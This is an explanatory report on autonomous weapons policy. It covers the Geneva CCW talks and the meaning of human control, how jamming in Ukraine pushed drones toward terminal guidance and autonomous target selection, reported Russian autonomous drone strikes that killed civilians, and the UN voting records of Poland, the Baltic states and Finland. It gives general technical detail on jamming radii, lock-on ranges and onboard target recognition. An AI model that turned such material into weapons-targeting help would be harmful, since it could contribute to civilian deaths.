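# Autonomous Weapons and Drone Purchases in Poland, the Baltic States and Finland: Arms Control Positions and Procurement since 2022

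## The Geneva talks and the words used for human control

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed since 2014 whether such weapons need their own rules, mostly in Geneva among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland are all parties. These five NATO members, here called the Eastern flank states, tell the United Nations that humans must stay in control of force. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they have also bought large numbers of drones and loitering munitions. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead, which can circle over an area, find a target and destroy itself in the attack.

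Whether the purchases fit the five countries' statements depends a good deal on what "control" means, which states have never agreed on. The five do not always act together. In 2024 Poland and the three Baltic states abstained on the UN resolution on autonomous weapons, but Finland did not.

### How the convention works

Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks in a newsletter, explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that the CCW is a framework convention. Its five protocols each set rules for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons inside the CCW usually want a further protocol.

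The 128 parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a text passes if nobody objects, so one government can block a decision that the other 127 want. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts this among the most prominent criticisms of the talks. Geith (2026) found in *Lowest Common Denominator* that several great powers consistently oppose new rules, while weaker states form coalitions to gain influence. Together, these practices hinder the gradual trading of concessions that a consensus rule normally encourages.

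The opposing argument is that a treaty Russia, China and the United States refuse to sign would not bind some of the world's largest armed forces. Russia says that talks on autonomous weapons outside the Geneva forum would be counterproductive.

After informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. It produced reports and conclusions for years before the parties gave it a more concrete task in November 2023, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The wording appears in the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). It left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that opposed a treaty could still help to draft. The GGE also had to adopt its own report by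 consensus and submit it to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026.

### From rolling text to set of elements

The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states in favour of moving to negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. Most of the increase came in one week in March 2026, when a group of African states joined.

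The last session opened on 31 August 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that opening, records In den Bosch reminding delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours. On the final Friday he stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past midnight while formally still on its last day. The official adoption date is therefore 4 September, although the session ended in the early hours of the 5th.

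In den Bosch summarised the result for the Review Conference's preparatory committee a few days later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The set of elements opens with a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It affirms that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, applies to them, and it adds prohibitions and regulations. It requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. It then sets out measures to reduce risk over the life of a weapon, followed by provisions on responsibility. The set follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulates the rest.

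To reach consensus, negotiators weakened widely supported provisions at the insistence of Russia, the United States and other states, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). They removed references to the design and development of weapons and to ethical considerations, and narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law alone.

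The cut that matters most for human control removed predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had tried to prevent it. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the July draft, called adequate predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little control over it after launch. In den Bosch could point to one surviving requirement, that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement covers some of the same points in less detail.

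The ICRC had also asked for two additions to the July draft. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The second, which earlier drafts had contained, would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and radars. The ICRC wanted this limit because a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the time the weapon strikes, whereas a tank remains a military target.

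### Paragraph 25

The working characterisation in paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components that together can find, choose and attack a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Before the adoption, In den Bosch stated for the record how the GGE had understood this paragraph. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. He said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", not the purpose for which engineers designed it or its primary function. Some delegations had proposed tests based on purpose or function, but the GGE had not adopted them.

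This is a broad test for drone buyers. If an army buys a munition that a pilot normally steers by video, but that also has a software mode in which it searches for armoured vehicles by itself, the munition falls within the characterisation on the Chair's reading. This is so even if the army's doctrine is to leave that mode switched off. A ministry's assurance that it will always use a weapon with a pilot describes its policy but does not establish what the weapon can do.

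The other recorded understanding concerns targets. A passage in paragraph 25 covers targets that people set in advance, and it distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a set of potential targets or their characteristics. In den Bosch explained that a specific group is one that the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have picked out themselves, such as one particular formation. Setting a class of targets does not take a system out of the characterisation if the system decides which objects within the class to attack.

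Take an officer who marks six tanks on a road and launches munitions at those six. The officer has chosen the group. If the officer tells the same munitions to attack any tank inside a square of ten kilometres by ten, the software chooses. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), already contained the basic point, that an operator who sets the parameters of a target does not thereby remove the system from the characterisation. (LAWS is the usual abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

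When In den Bosch invited comments on these understandings, only Türkiye spoke, and it began by saying it would not discuss paragraph 25. This response is weak evidence of agreement. The international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that states agree, and argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) that the formula leaves key questions unresolved.

Sari worries most about the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts used "functionally integrated", which limited the characterisation to components that a weapon needs in order to work. A weather station that feeds data to a missile battery would fall outside that wording, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch maintained that the new phrase has the same meaning, but Sari thinks it is looser. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow,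 so nobody can say beforehand exactly which parts make up the weapon system. Combined with "capable", the phrase might oblige states to carry out legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires such reviews for new weapons.

Delegations also disagreed over the word "lethal". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, some objected that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a feature of the weapon itself. On the Chair's reading, a weapon is lethal if it can kill, whatever its designers intended. A munition built to hit tanks therefore qualifies, since a hit can kill the crew. An interceptor that destroys unmanned drones is a harder case, because it is not meant to kill anyone but might be able to.

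### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties then had to decide what to do with the set of elements. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

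Neither passed. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a two-year mandate for the GGE to elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States left its legal form open and, according to JURIST, a legal news service, will choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework only after the drafting ends. The GGE is due to meet in March 2027 and again in August and September.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing IHL already covers the technology. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Both reactions are fair, since the word "elaborate" commits the GGE to drafting, which the 2023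 mandate did not quite do, but any state that dislikes the draft can still refuse to make it law.

### Meaningful, or appropriate to the context

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that shares its name with the treaty article on weapon reviews. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, explained the idea to a CCW expert meeting in April 2016. He started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without real awareness of what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantial sense. The word "meaningful" therefore indicates that human control must be more than nominal, but it does not specify how much is enough.

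Moyes proposed several requirements for human control. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the place of use. A person must judge and act in time and be able to intervene later where necessary, and someone must be accountable afterwards.

Moyes's legal argument depends on the meaning of "attack". IHL requires the people who plan or decide upon each attack to check the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians and call the attack off if circumstances change. If commanders may treat a week of weapons hunting independently across a whole region as one attack, they can meet these duties with a single judgement at the start, and the duties lose most of their effect. Moyes feared that autonomy would stretch the concept in this way without any change in the law.

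The Geneva drafts used a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the required human role vary with the situation. This flexibility makes sense because a ship's crew facing a missile over open water has seconds to react and few civilians to worry about, unlike a drone team above a village. In 2016 Moyes considered "appropriate" but preferred "meaningful" because it is general and does not depend on the context, though he conceded that either adjective stays vague until states define the control they want. The difficulty with the Geneva phrase is that the state using the weapon will usually decide what the context permits. Delegates were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025).

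Campaigners and the ICRC still favour the stronger wording. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots argued that accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control. Several military powers want weaker wording than the Geneva phrase. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with IHL but would leave its forms and methods to each state. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of use.

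The United States refused the term "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", as Varella reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026). Many delegations rejected that as too weak to protect civilians. In presenting the adopted text, In den Bosch spoke of "control and human judgment". This wording avoids the exact phrase "human control", which may have helped the two sides agree.

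A government that says it supports human control may mean a minimum level of control for every weapon, a standard that varies with circumstances, or only what existing law already requires.

### What to ask about a weapon

A weapon in flight can be remotely controlled, supervised or autonomous. A person steers a remotely controlled weapon and chooses its target, and it cannot attack without that person. A supervised weapon finds and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon needs nobody after activation. The last two categories can overlap. The US Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as autonomous even when an operator can override them, as Conn (2016) notes in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*. A weapon with an override also seems to meet the test in paragraph 25, since it can attack without anyone using the override.

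Terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target with or without a radio link to the operator, blurs the categories further. Typically the operator picks a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to the image, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. A person has chosen that vehicle, but if the lock breaks and the software locks on to a similar one nearby, no person has chosen the new target. Sales brochures may use the same phrase for both cases.

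Labels like "autonomous" or "human in the loop" therefore settle little. It is more useful to ask four things about each weapon.

- **Who picks the target?** The duty to verify a target attaches to the specific person or object under attack and not to a category, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not tell anyone whether the thing on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari (2026) concludes in a working paper that nobody can fully discharge this duty at the moment of activation if the weapon has yet to find its target.
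- **Can the weapon attack after it loses its link?** Some drones crash, hover or fly home when the signal goes. Others carry on. For a weapon that carries on, the operator's last decision is whatever he or she decided before the link failed. Jamming in Ukraine has made this an everyday matter.
- **Can a person abort the attack?** An abort needs a working link, a picture good enough to show that something is wrong, and enough time to act. A button that works only while the link holds gives no control during a jammed approach. Moyes adds that information goes stale, so a weapon that flies for longer has more need of a way to stop it.
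- **What limits of time, area and target type apply?** The GGE concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises. Moyes gives the reasoning: in environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer flight means less predictability and so less control. A large patch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small piece of land. It also matters whether the limits sit in the software or only in the orders.

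A weapon can allow human control in one respect but not in another. A person may choose a munition's target but be unable to abort the strike, or the munition may choose its own target within an area so small and empty that the commander knows fairly well what it will hit. Manufacturers do not always publish enough to answer all four questions, and an army can change some of the answers with a software update after delivery.

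Decision-support software recommends targets to a person, who then orders the strike. SIPRI judged that the GGE's draft characterisation would not cover such software, but Moyes's example of a person who presses a button without thinking still applies to it.

### How to read the purchase figures

The large drone numbers that defence ministries and companies publish refer to different things. An announced figure is a quantity or budget that a minister intends, and parliament, prices or a new government may change it. A framework agreement sets terms, and often a ceiling, for orders over several years, but the ministry may never order up to the ceiling. A contracted figure is a firm order with quantities and dates. A delivered figure counts what the armed forces have received, though crews may still be in training.

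Donations to Ukraine need a separate column because they do not add to the donor's arsenal. Some states give drones from their own stock, which reduces what they hold, and others pay a factory to ship drones directly to Ukraine. Both kinds of donation show what a government is willing to see used in war.

The stages overlap, so adding them up counts the same munitions more than once. If a ministry announces 1,000 munitions, signs a framework for up to 1,000, orders 300, receives 120 and sends 50 of those to Ukraine, the figures add up to 2,470. But the ministry holds only 70, has another 180 on firm order, and may order the remaining 700.

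Units also vary, since a "system" or "set" may contain one drone or a dozen, plus launchers and ground stations. The price may include training and spare parts, so dividing the contract value by the number of drones rarely gives the cost of one. Headline totals often combine loitering munitions with reconnaissance drones that carry no warhead. The reconnaissance drones matter for human control mainly when they send targets to weapons.

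## How jamming in Ukraine changed what drone operators decide

Most armed drones depend on a radio link to the person who flies them. Jamming breaks the link by broadcasting strong radio signals on the same frequencies. Both sides in Ukraine jam constantly, and drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions there, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. How much a person decides in a strike therefore depends largely on what the drone does after it loses the link.

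### A strike with a manual pilot

A first-person-view (FPV) drone sends live video to a pilot, who steers it by hand into the target. CSIS counts three to six people for one such strike, including an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Such a team might, for example, be looking for a military truck on a road behind the front.

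1. Launch: the commander decides to send an armed drone to this stretch of road.
2. Search: the pilot flies along the road and decides where to look.
3. Recognition: the pilot, and perhaps others watching the same video, judge whether the shape on the screen is a military truck.
4. Choice of target: the commander orders an attack on this particular truck.
5. Approach: the pilot steers towards the truck and can still turn away if a civilian car pulls up beside it.
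6. Impact: the pilot picks the point to hit.

People decide something at every stage, but they have less control over the last two than it appears. Ukrainian operators described video delays of two to three seconds to Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the March 2025 CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 55 to 85 metres in that time, so a pilot who sees a child step into the road may already be too late to steer away.

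According to CSIS, Russian units put portable jammers on or near valuable equipment to protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and use large transmitters to disrupt much wider areas. A manually piloted drone that enters a portable jammer's range usually crashes or drifts off course. It may still hurt someone where it comes down, but it has no software to select a new target.

### The same strike when the link fails near the target

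With terminal guidance, the first four stages can stay the same, and the software takes over once the pilot has locked on to the truck. In VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, the pilot can still make small corrections as long as the link holds.

Suppose the pilot locks on to a truck from one kilometre away and the drone loses its link 300 metres from the target. At 100 kilometres an hour the whole approach takes 36 seconds, and nobody can stop the drone for the last 11. If the pilot was still watching when the link failed, the last human decision to attack the truck was at most a few seconds old. The team chose the target itself and was unable to abort only for a short time.

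This holds only if the software stays on the same truck. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the guidance of the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone. After the operator locks on, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, and it continues the attack if the signal is lost. It does not classify the object, so if the truck passes close to a bus, such a system cannot identify the bus as the wrong target.

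Software can also do part of the recognition before the pilot locks on. According to CSIS, target-recognition software on Ukrainian drones could pick out objects in combat at an average of one kilometre by early 2025, up from 300 metres. A speaker in Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), a report for Radio Svoboda, praises software that draws a square around a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not even see. A pilot who locks on to such a square has formally chosen a target but relies on the software to identify it as a truck, which is close to Moyes's example of the "fire" button.

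### A weapon sent to search an area

In the third strike, the commander knows only that military trucks use the area. The team programs the weapon to search for trucks in an area of, say, five kilometres by five.

The commander makes every human decision at launch, choosing the area, the class of object to attack and how long the weapon may search, and judging whether the likely harm to civilians is acceptable. Software then searches, recognises something as a truck, chooses it over other trucks, approaches and strikes. No person has seen the truck it hits. If the weapon has no communications link, no one can call off the attack, even if civilians have moved into the area since launch.

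ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its software can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, among other things. Recognising civilian cars may help a weapon avoid them, but it would also let the weapon attack them, depending on a setting that somebody chooses before launch. ZIR also said its work towards full autonomy includes loading missions to find and destroy targets within a set zone.

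A strike does not belong to this third kind just because the drone flies a long way without a radio link. Ukraine's long-range drones use software mainly to navigate to a refinery or airfield that planners chose long before. They follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints past Russian air defences and compare the ground below with stored images. An operator of one of these drones, the Lyutyi, said that he receives a 15-to-20-page document on the target and the mission. In early 2025 operators still flew most of the Lyutyi's final approach by hand.

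### How much terminal guidance restores

The most commonly repeated figures come from Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It contains users' estimates and companies' claims about their own products.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 10–15% of missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed | Front-line operators |
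| 30–50% succeed with highly skilled operators | Front-line operators |
| 10–20% rises to 70–80% with autonomous navigation | Interviewees from several military organisations and companies |
| One or two drones per target instead of eight or nine | The same study's estimate of the saving |
| Lock from 1 km, autonomous flight up to 3 km, precision of about 90 cm | ZIR, on its own product |
| Hits on targets moving at up to 80 km/h | Manufacturers, on VGI-9 |

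None of these figures is a measurement in the usual sense. The first four draw at least partly on the experience of people who use the drones, so they are more informative than a sales brochure, but the interviewees who agreed on the rise to 70–80 per cent included companies that sell guidance. The number of drones per target is not independent support, because eight or nine drones for one hit is the same as a success rate of 11 to 13 per cent.

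CSIS says terminal guidance makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, though its own ranges imply a gain of between 3.5 times (from 20 to 70 per cent) and eight times (from 10 to 80 per cent). The gain is much smaller for highly skilled pilots, between 1.4 and 2.7 times. Terminal guidance therefore partly substitutes for skill, and CSIS reports that training on the autonomous functions takes between 30 minutes and a day.

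Jamming was only one cause of the low rates. Interviewees also blamed pilot error under stress, hills and buildings that block the signal, and the difficulty of hitting a moving vehicle with delayed video. Terminal guidance helps with all of these, so the rise to 70–80 per cent does not measure how many strikes jamming had prevented. The rates are also reported without launch counts. If the higher figure includes only drones that got close enough to lock on, it leaves out those lost on the way and overstates how well the technology works. "Success" meant landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a tank was likely to be hit, but not necessarily at a weak point.

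The physical argument for terminal guidance is stronger than the statistics. A drone that locks onto its target from one kilometre away is still well outside a jamming zone of 200 to 300 metres, and it then needs no signal to cross that zone. That explains why armies want the technology even if the true success rate is 50 per cent.

Ukrainian forces began buying AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when they bought 10,000, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Bondar estimated the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of its 2025 purchases, which would have meant about a million drones. The estimate does not cover deliveries. According to Bondar, every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has basic AI functions by default, and one count put launches of the Molniya-2 at about 2,200 in September 2025.

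The hit rates are for the drones of 2024 and early 2025, and both drones and countermeasures have changed since. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development"), published in October 2026, Maksym Savanevskyi discusses why jamming may be losing its effect on AI-guided drones and what dummy targets can achieve. Dummies work by deceiving a drone's target recognition. A jammed manual drone usually fails to hit anything, whereas a guided drone that takes a dummy for a tank attacks the wrong object. Attacking an inflatable tank wastes one drone, but the same kind of mistake with a tractor could kill a farmer.

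### Fibre-optic drones

Fibre-optic drones are another way to counter jamming, and they keep the pilot in control. The drone unrolls a thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries the video and steering commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. In the strike on the truck, the pilot would see the last 300 metres and could still turn the drone away.

Vivdych (2026) reported in September, in *20% to 70%*, that these drones make up 70 per cent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The share may be quite different in the rest of Ukraine's forces. Still, the increase makes it hard to argue that jamming forces an army to give up the link between drone and operator.

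The cable, however, adds weight, which reduces the explosive a drone can carry and the time it can stay in the air, and it limits the drone's range to the cable's length. According to Bondar, the advantage of the Molniya's guidance is that it resists jamming about as well without the loss of range. The basic Molniya flies 30 to 40 kilometres and the Molniya-2 up to 80. A reconnaissance version reportedly communicates through Starlink satellites, an alternative to a radio link at those distances.

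Fibre also does nothing about the shortage of soldiers, because each drone still needs its own pilot. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine is building autonomy into drones and ground robots so that one person can control several at once, and that a bomber unit called Lasar's Group has run a raid by five aircraft with one operator. This reason for autonomy would remain even if jamming stopped. It also affects control differently, because an operator with five drones has less attention for each target even when every link works.

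The case for autonomy is weakest at short range, where a cable can replace the radio link. It is stronger for weapons that must fly far and find moving vehicles, and for armies that have more drones than pilots. An official who cites Ukraine to support autonomous weapons should specify which of these cases applies.

### Attacks in which the machine may have chosen the target

Nover reported in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that, in early 2025, Bondar believed nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine. A year later, Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

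The drone is the V2U, which carries a warhead of up to three kilograms. Ukraine's military intelligence published its findings in June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dated the drone's first known combat use to February of that year, but cautioned that the reports might not be true. The best evidence comes from V2Us that Ukrainians recovered. Those from June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, through which an operator could have had some influence. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, but had a small Nvidia computer able to run image recognition.

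Reports of the V2U's behaviour are less solid. Bondar writes that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. She treats this as autonomous target selection, but V2Us recovered one and two months later still carried modems, so a human operator may have redirected them. Bondar also suggests that V2Us recognise each other by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

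The best-known case is an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians near a petrol station. The New York Times reported in August that the drone was autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains that the report relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who examined the wreckage. They said that an operator had programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station and pick out its final target there by itself. Its software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks.

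The investigators held this view because the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. They also cited the small Nvidia computer, which was unencrypted, so experts could view its terrain images and the code that listed the kinds of target it would attack. Without antennas, nobody could steer the drones at the end of their flight, but that is also true of older cruise missiles. Only the code is direct evidence of whether the software chose the target.

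Outside evidence supports some of this. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, and Nvidia confirmed from pictures that they were its Jetson Orin modules. But the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the analysis of the code comes only from the Ukrainian side. Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, though that does not make the findings wrong.

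Headlines such as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) are only partly accurate, even if every detail is right. A person chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software chose at most which object there to hit, so the strike falls somewhere between the second and third examples above. The software apparently did not select the people who died either. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached its target. The deaths followed from that navigation failure and from a human decision to send an unsupervised drone there, with nobody able to abort the attack when it went wrong.

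Bondar called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian autonomous drone, but her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were wounded, not killed, or if she considers the evidence on them weaker. Still, the claim that this was the first case is less certain than it appeared in headlines.

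Experts also disagree about how much autonomy any of these weapons has. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first statement seems to require that a drone receive a goal and work out its own route, target and method of attack. The Geneva characterisation in paragraph 25 is less demanding, and a V2U that works as Ukraine describes would probably meet it.

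Outsiders can easily mistake human piloting for AI guidance, or the reverse. The Russian company ZALA Aero said its Lancet loitering munition had hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, and the reported upgrades suggested that AI guided the Lancet in the final phase. Ukrainian specialists who watched the video told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's. A manufacturer may benefit from exaggerating a weapon's autonomy, and an army that breaks the law may benefit from hiding that autonomy.

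It is reasonably well established that both sides use terminal guidance on targets that a person has chosen, and that Russia has launched armed drones that no person could control in flight. Some of these drones probably chose their own targets, but the evidence for this still comes mostly from Ukrainian examinations.

### Ukraine's own position

In March 2025 Ukrainian law and policy did not define autonomy or autonomous weapons. According to CSIS, Ukrainian officials and soldiers often called a drone "autonomous" if it was merely unmanned or could navigate by itself. Without a definition, it is unclear which weapons any Ukrainian promise of human control covers.

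Ukrainian commanders told CSIS that they wanted to take soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has many more of them, and to use as much autonomy as would improve results. They expected people to still decide whether to attack. CSIS found at the time that these decisions remained "squarely in the human domain" and that operators could override the autonomous functions.

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in the summer of 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza. By late August, there were no reports of deaths from these attacks. Although testing is not general use, the Ukrainian government evidently does not consider it an absolute requirement that a human choose each target. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the issue to Ukrainian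 and foreign readers as one of balancing survival, autonomy and ethics.

Ukraine is a party to the CCW and did not block the set of elements in Geneva in September 2026. Russia did not block it either, so this is little evidence of what Ukraine would accept as law. Ukraine also has reason to doubt that the forum can restrain Russia. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the new mandate in November.

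## UN votes and joint statements, 2023 to 2026

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so individual states rarely have to take sides. The UN General Assembly votes, and it has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. A draft resolution goes first to the First Committee, where all 193 member states discuss disarmament, and a few weeks later to the full Assembly. The five Eastern flank states each had to respond to the same text on the same day, so their positions are easiest to compare in these votes.

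### How the five states voted

| | Resolution 78/241 (22 December 2023) | Resolution 79/62 (2 December 2024) | Resolution 80/57 (1 December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Yes | Abstained | Yes, by elimination |
| Latvia | Yes | Abstained | Yes, by elimination |
| Lithuania | Yes | Abstained | Yes, by elimination |
| Poland | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Finland | Yes | Yes | Yes, by elimination |
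| Ukraine, for comparison | Yes | Abstained | Yes, by elimination |
| All states: yes, no, abstained | 152, 4, 11 | 166, 3, 15 | 164, 6, 7 |

The first two columns come from the roll calls in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists every state that voted no or abstained. Poland abstained, and Finland and the Baltic states are in neither group. These four could have missed the vote, as 16 members did, but they all voted in both earlier years and are unlikely to have been absent together, so the Baltic states almost certainly went back to voting yes.

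In 2024, 26 of NATO's 32 members voted yes, including the United States. Besides Poland and the Baltic states, only Romania and Türkiye abstained. In 2025, Poland was the only EU member to abstain, and the United States voted no.

In October 2026 the First Committee adopted a fourth resolution with 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), up from 161 in committee for the 2024 text and 156 for the 2025 text. These totals do not show whether Poland was part of the increase.

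### What the Assembly asked for each year

The votes are hard to interpret without reading the resolutions, whose texts changed more than their titles suggest. In 2023 the General Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres for a report on the problems that autonomous weapons raise. He released it in August 2024, drawing on submissions from more than 73 countries.

The 2024 resolution went further and created a new forum. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), it approved "open informal consultations" in New York during 2025, in which all UN members, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry could take part. It included no mandate to negotiate a treaty, because a small number of states, notably the United States, had vigorously opposed one. It did note the Secretary-General's repeated calls to "urgently conclude negotiations" on a binding instrument.

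Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025, and the Assembly did not order any more. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the sponsors of the next resolution only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without specifying a format. They asked the CCW parties to work towards completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", and added a remark by the Secretary-General that the CCW's work was moving in the right direction. This disappointed the campaign. A government that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva had much less to object to than in 2024.

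### What an abstention means

An abstention has almost no effect on the result because the General Assembly counts only yes and no votes when determining a majority. The Assembly's resolutions on weapons are not binding. A government that abstains is present but declines to endorse the text as a whole, without indicating which paragraphs it objects to or how strongly.

The 15 abstentions of 2024 cannot have had a single cause, since they came from China, Iran, Israel and Ukraine as well as the Baltic states. A yes vote did not always mean support for a treaty either, as the United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 while opposing treaty negotiations. India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and is listed neither as voting no nor as abstaining in 2025, but this may not reflect growing support for a treaty. In December 2024 Human Rights Watch still counted India among the states that repeatedly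 blocked treaty proposals in Geneva.

These resolutions also did not put human control, strictly defined, to a vote. In the 2025 text the Assembly stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", which almost any weapon satisfies if a person launches it. The Assembly was more direct in another resolution adopted the same day, demanding "human control and oversight" over nuclear weapons command systems that use AI. That resolution had a far weaker result, with 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. France, the United Kingdom, Russia and the United States were among the opponents, but Poland, the Baltic states and Finland were not. States were evidently voting on nuclear policy at least as much as on human control.

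Poland's abstentions therefore do not show that it rejects human control. A yes vote imposed no obligations, so neither Poland's abstentions nor Finland's yes votes conflicted with their drone contracts.

### Why four of the five abstained in 2024

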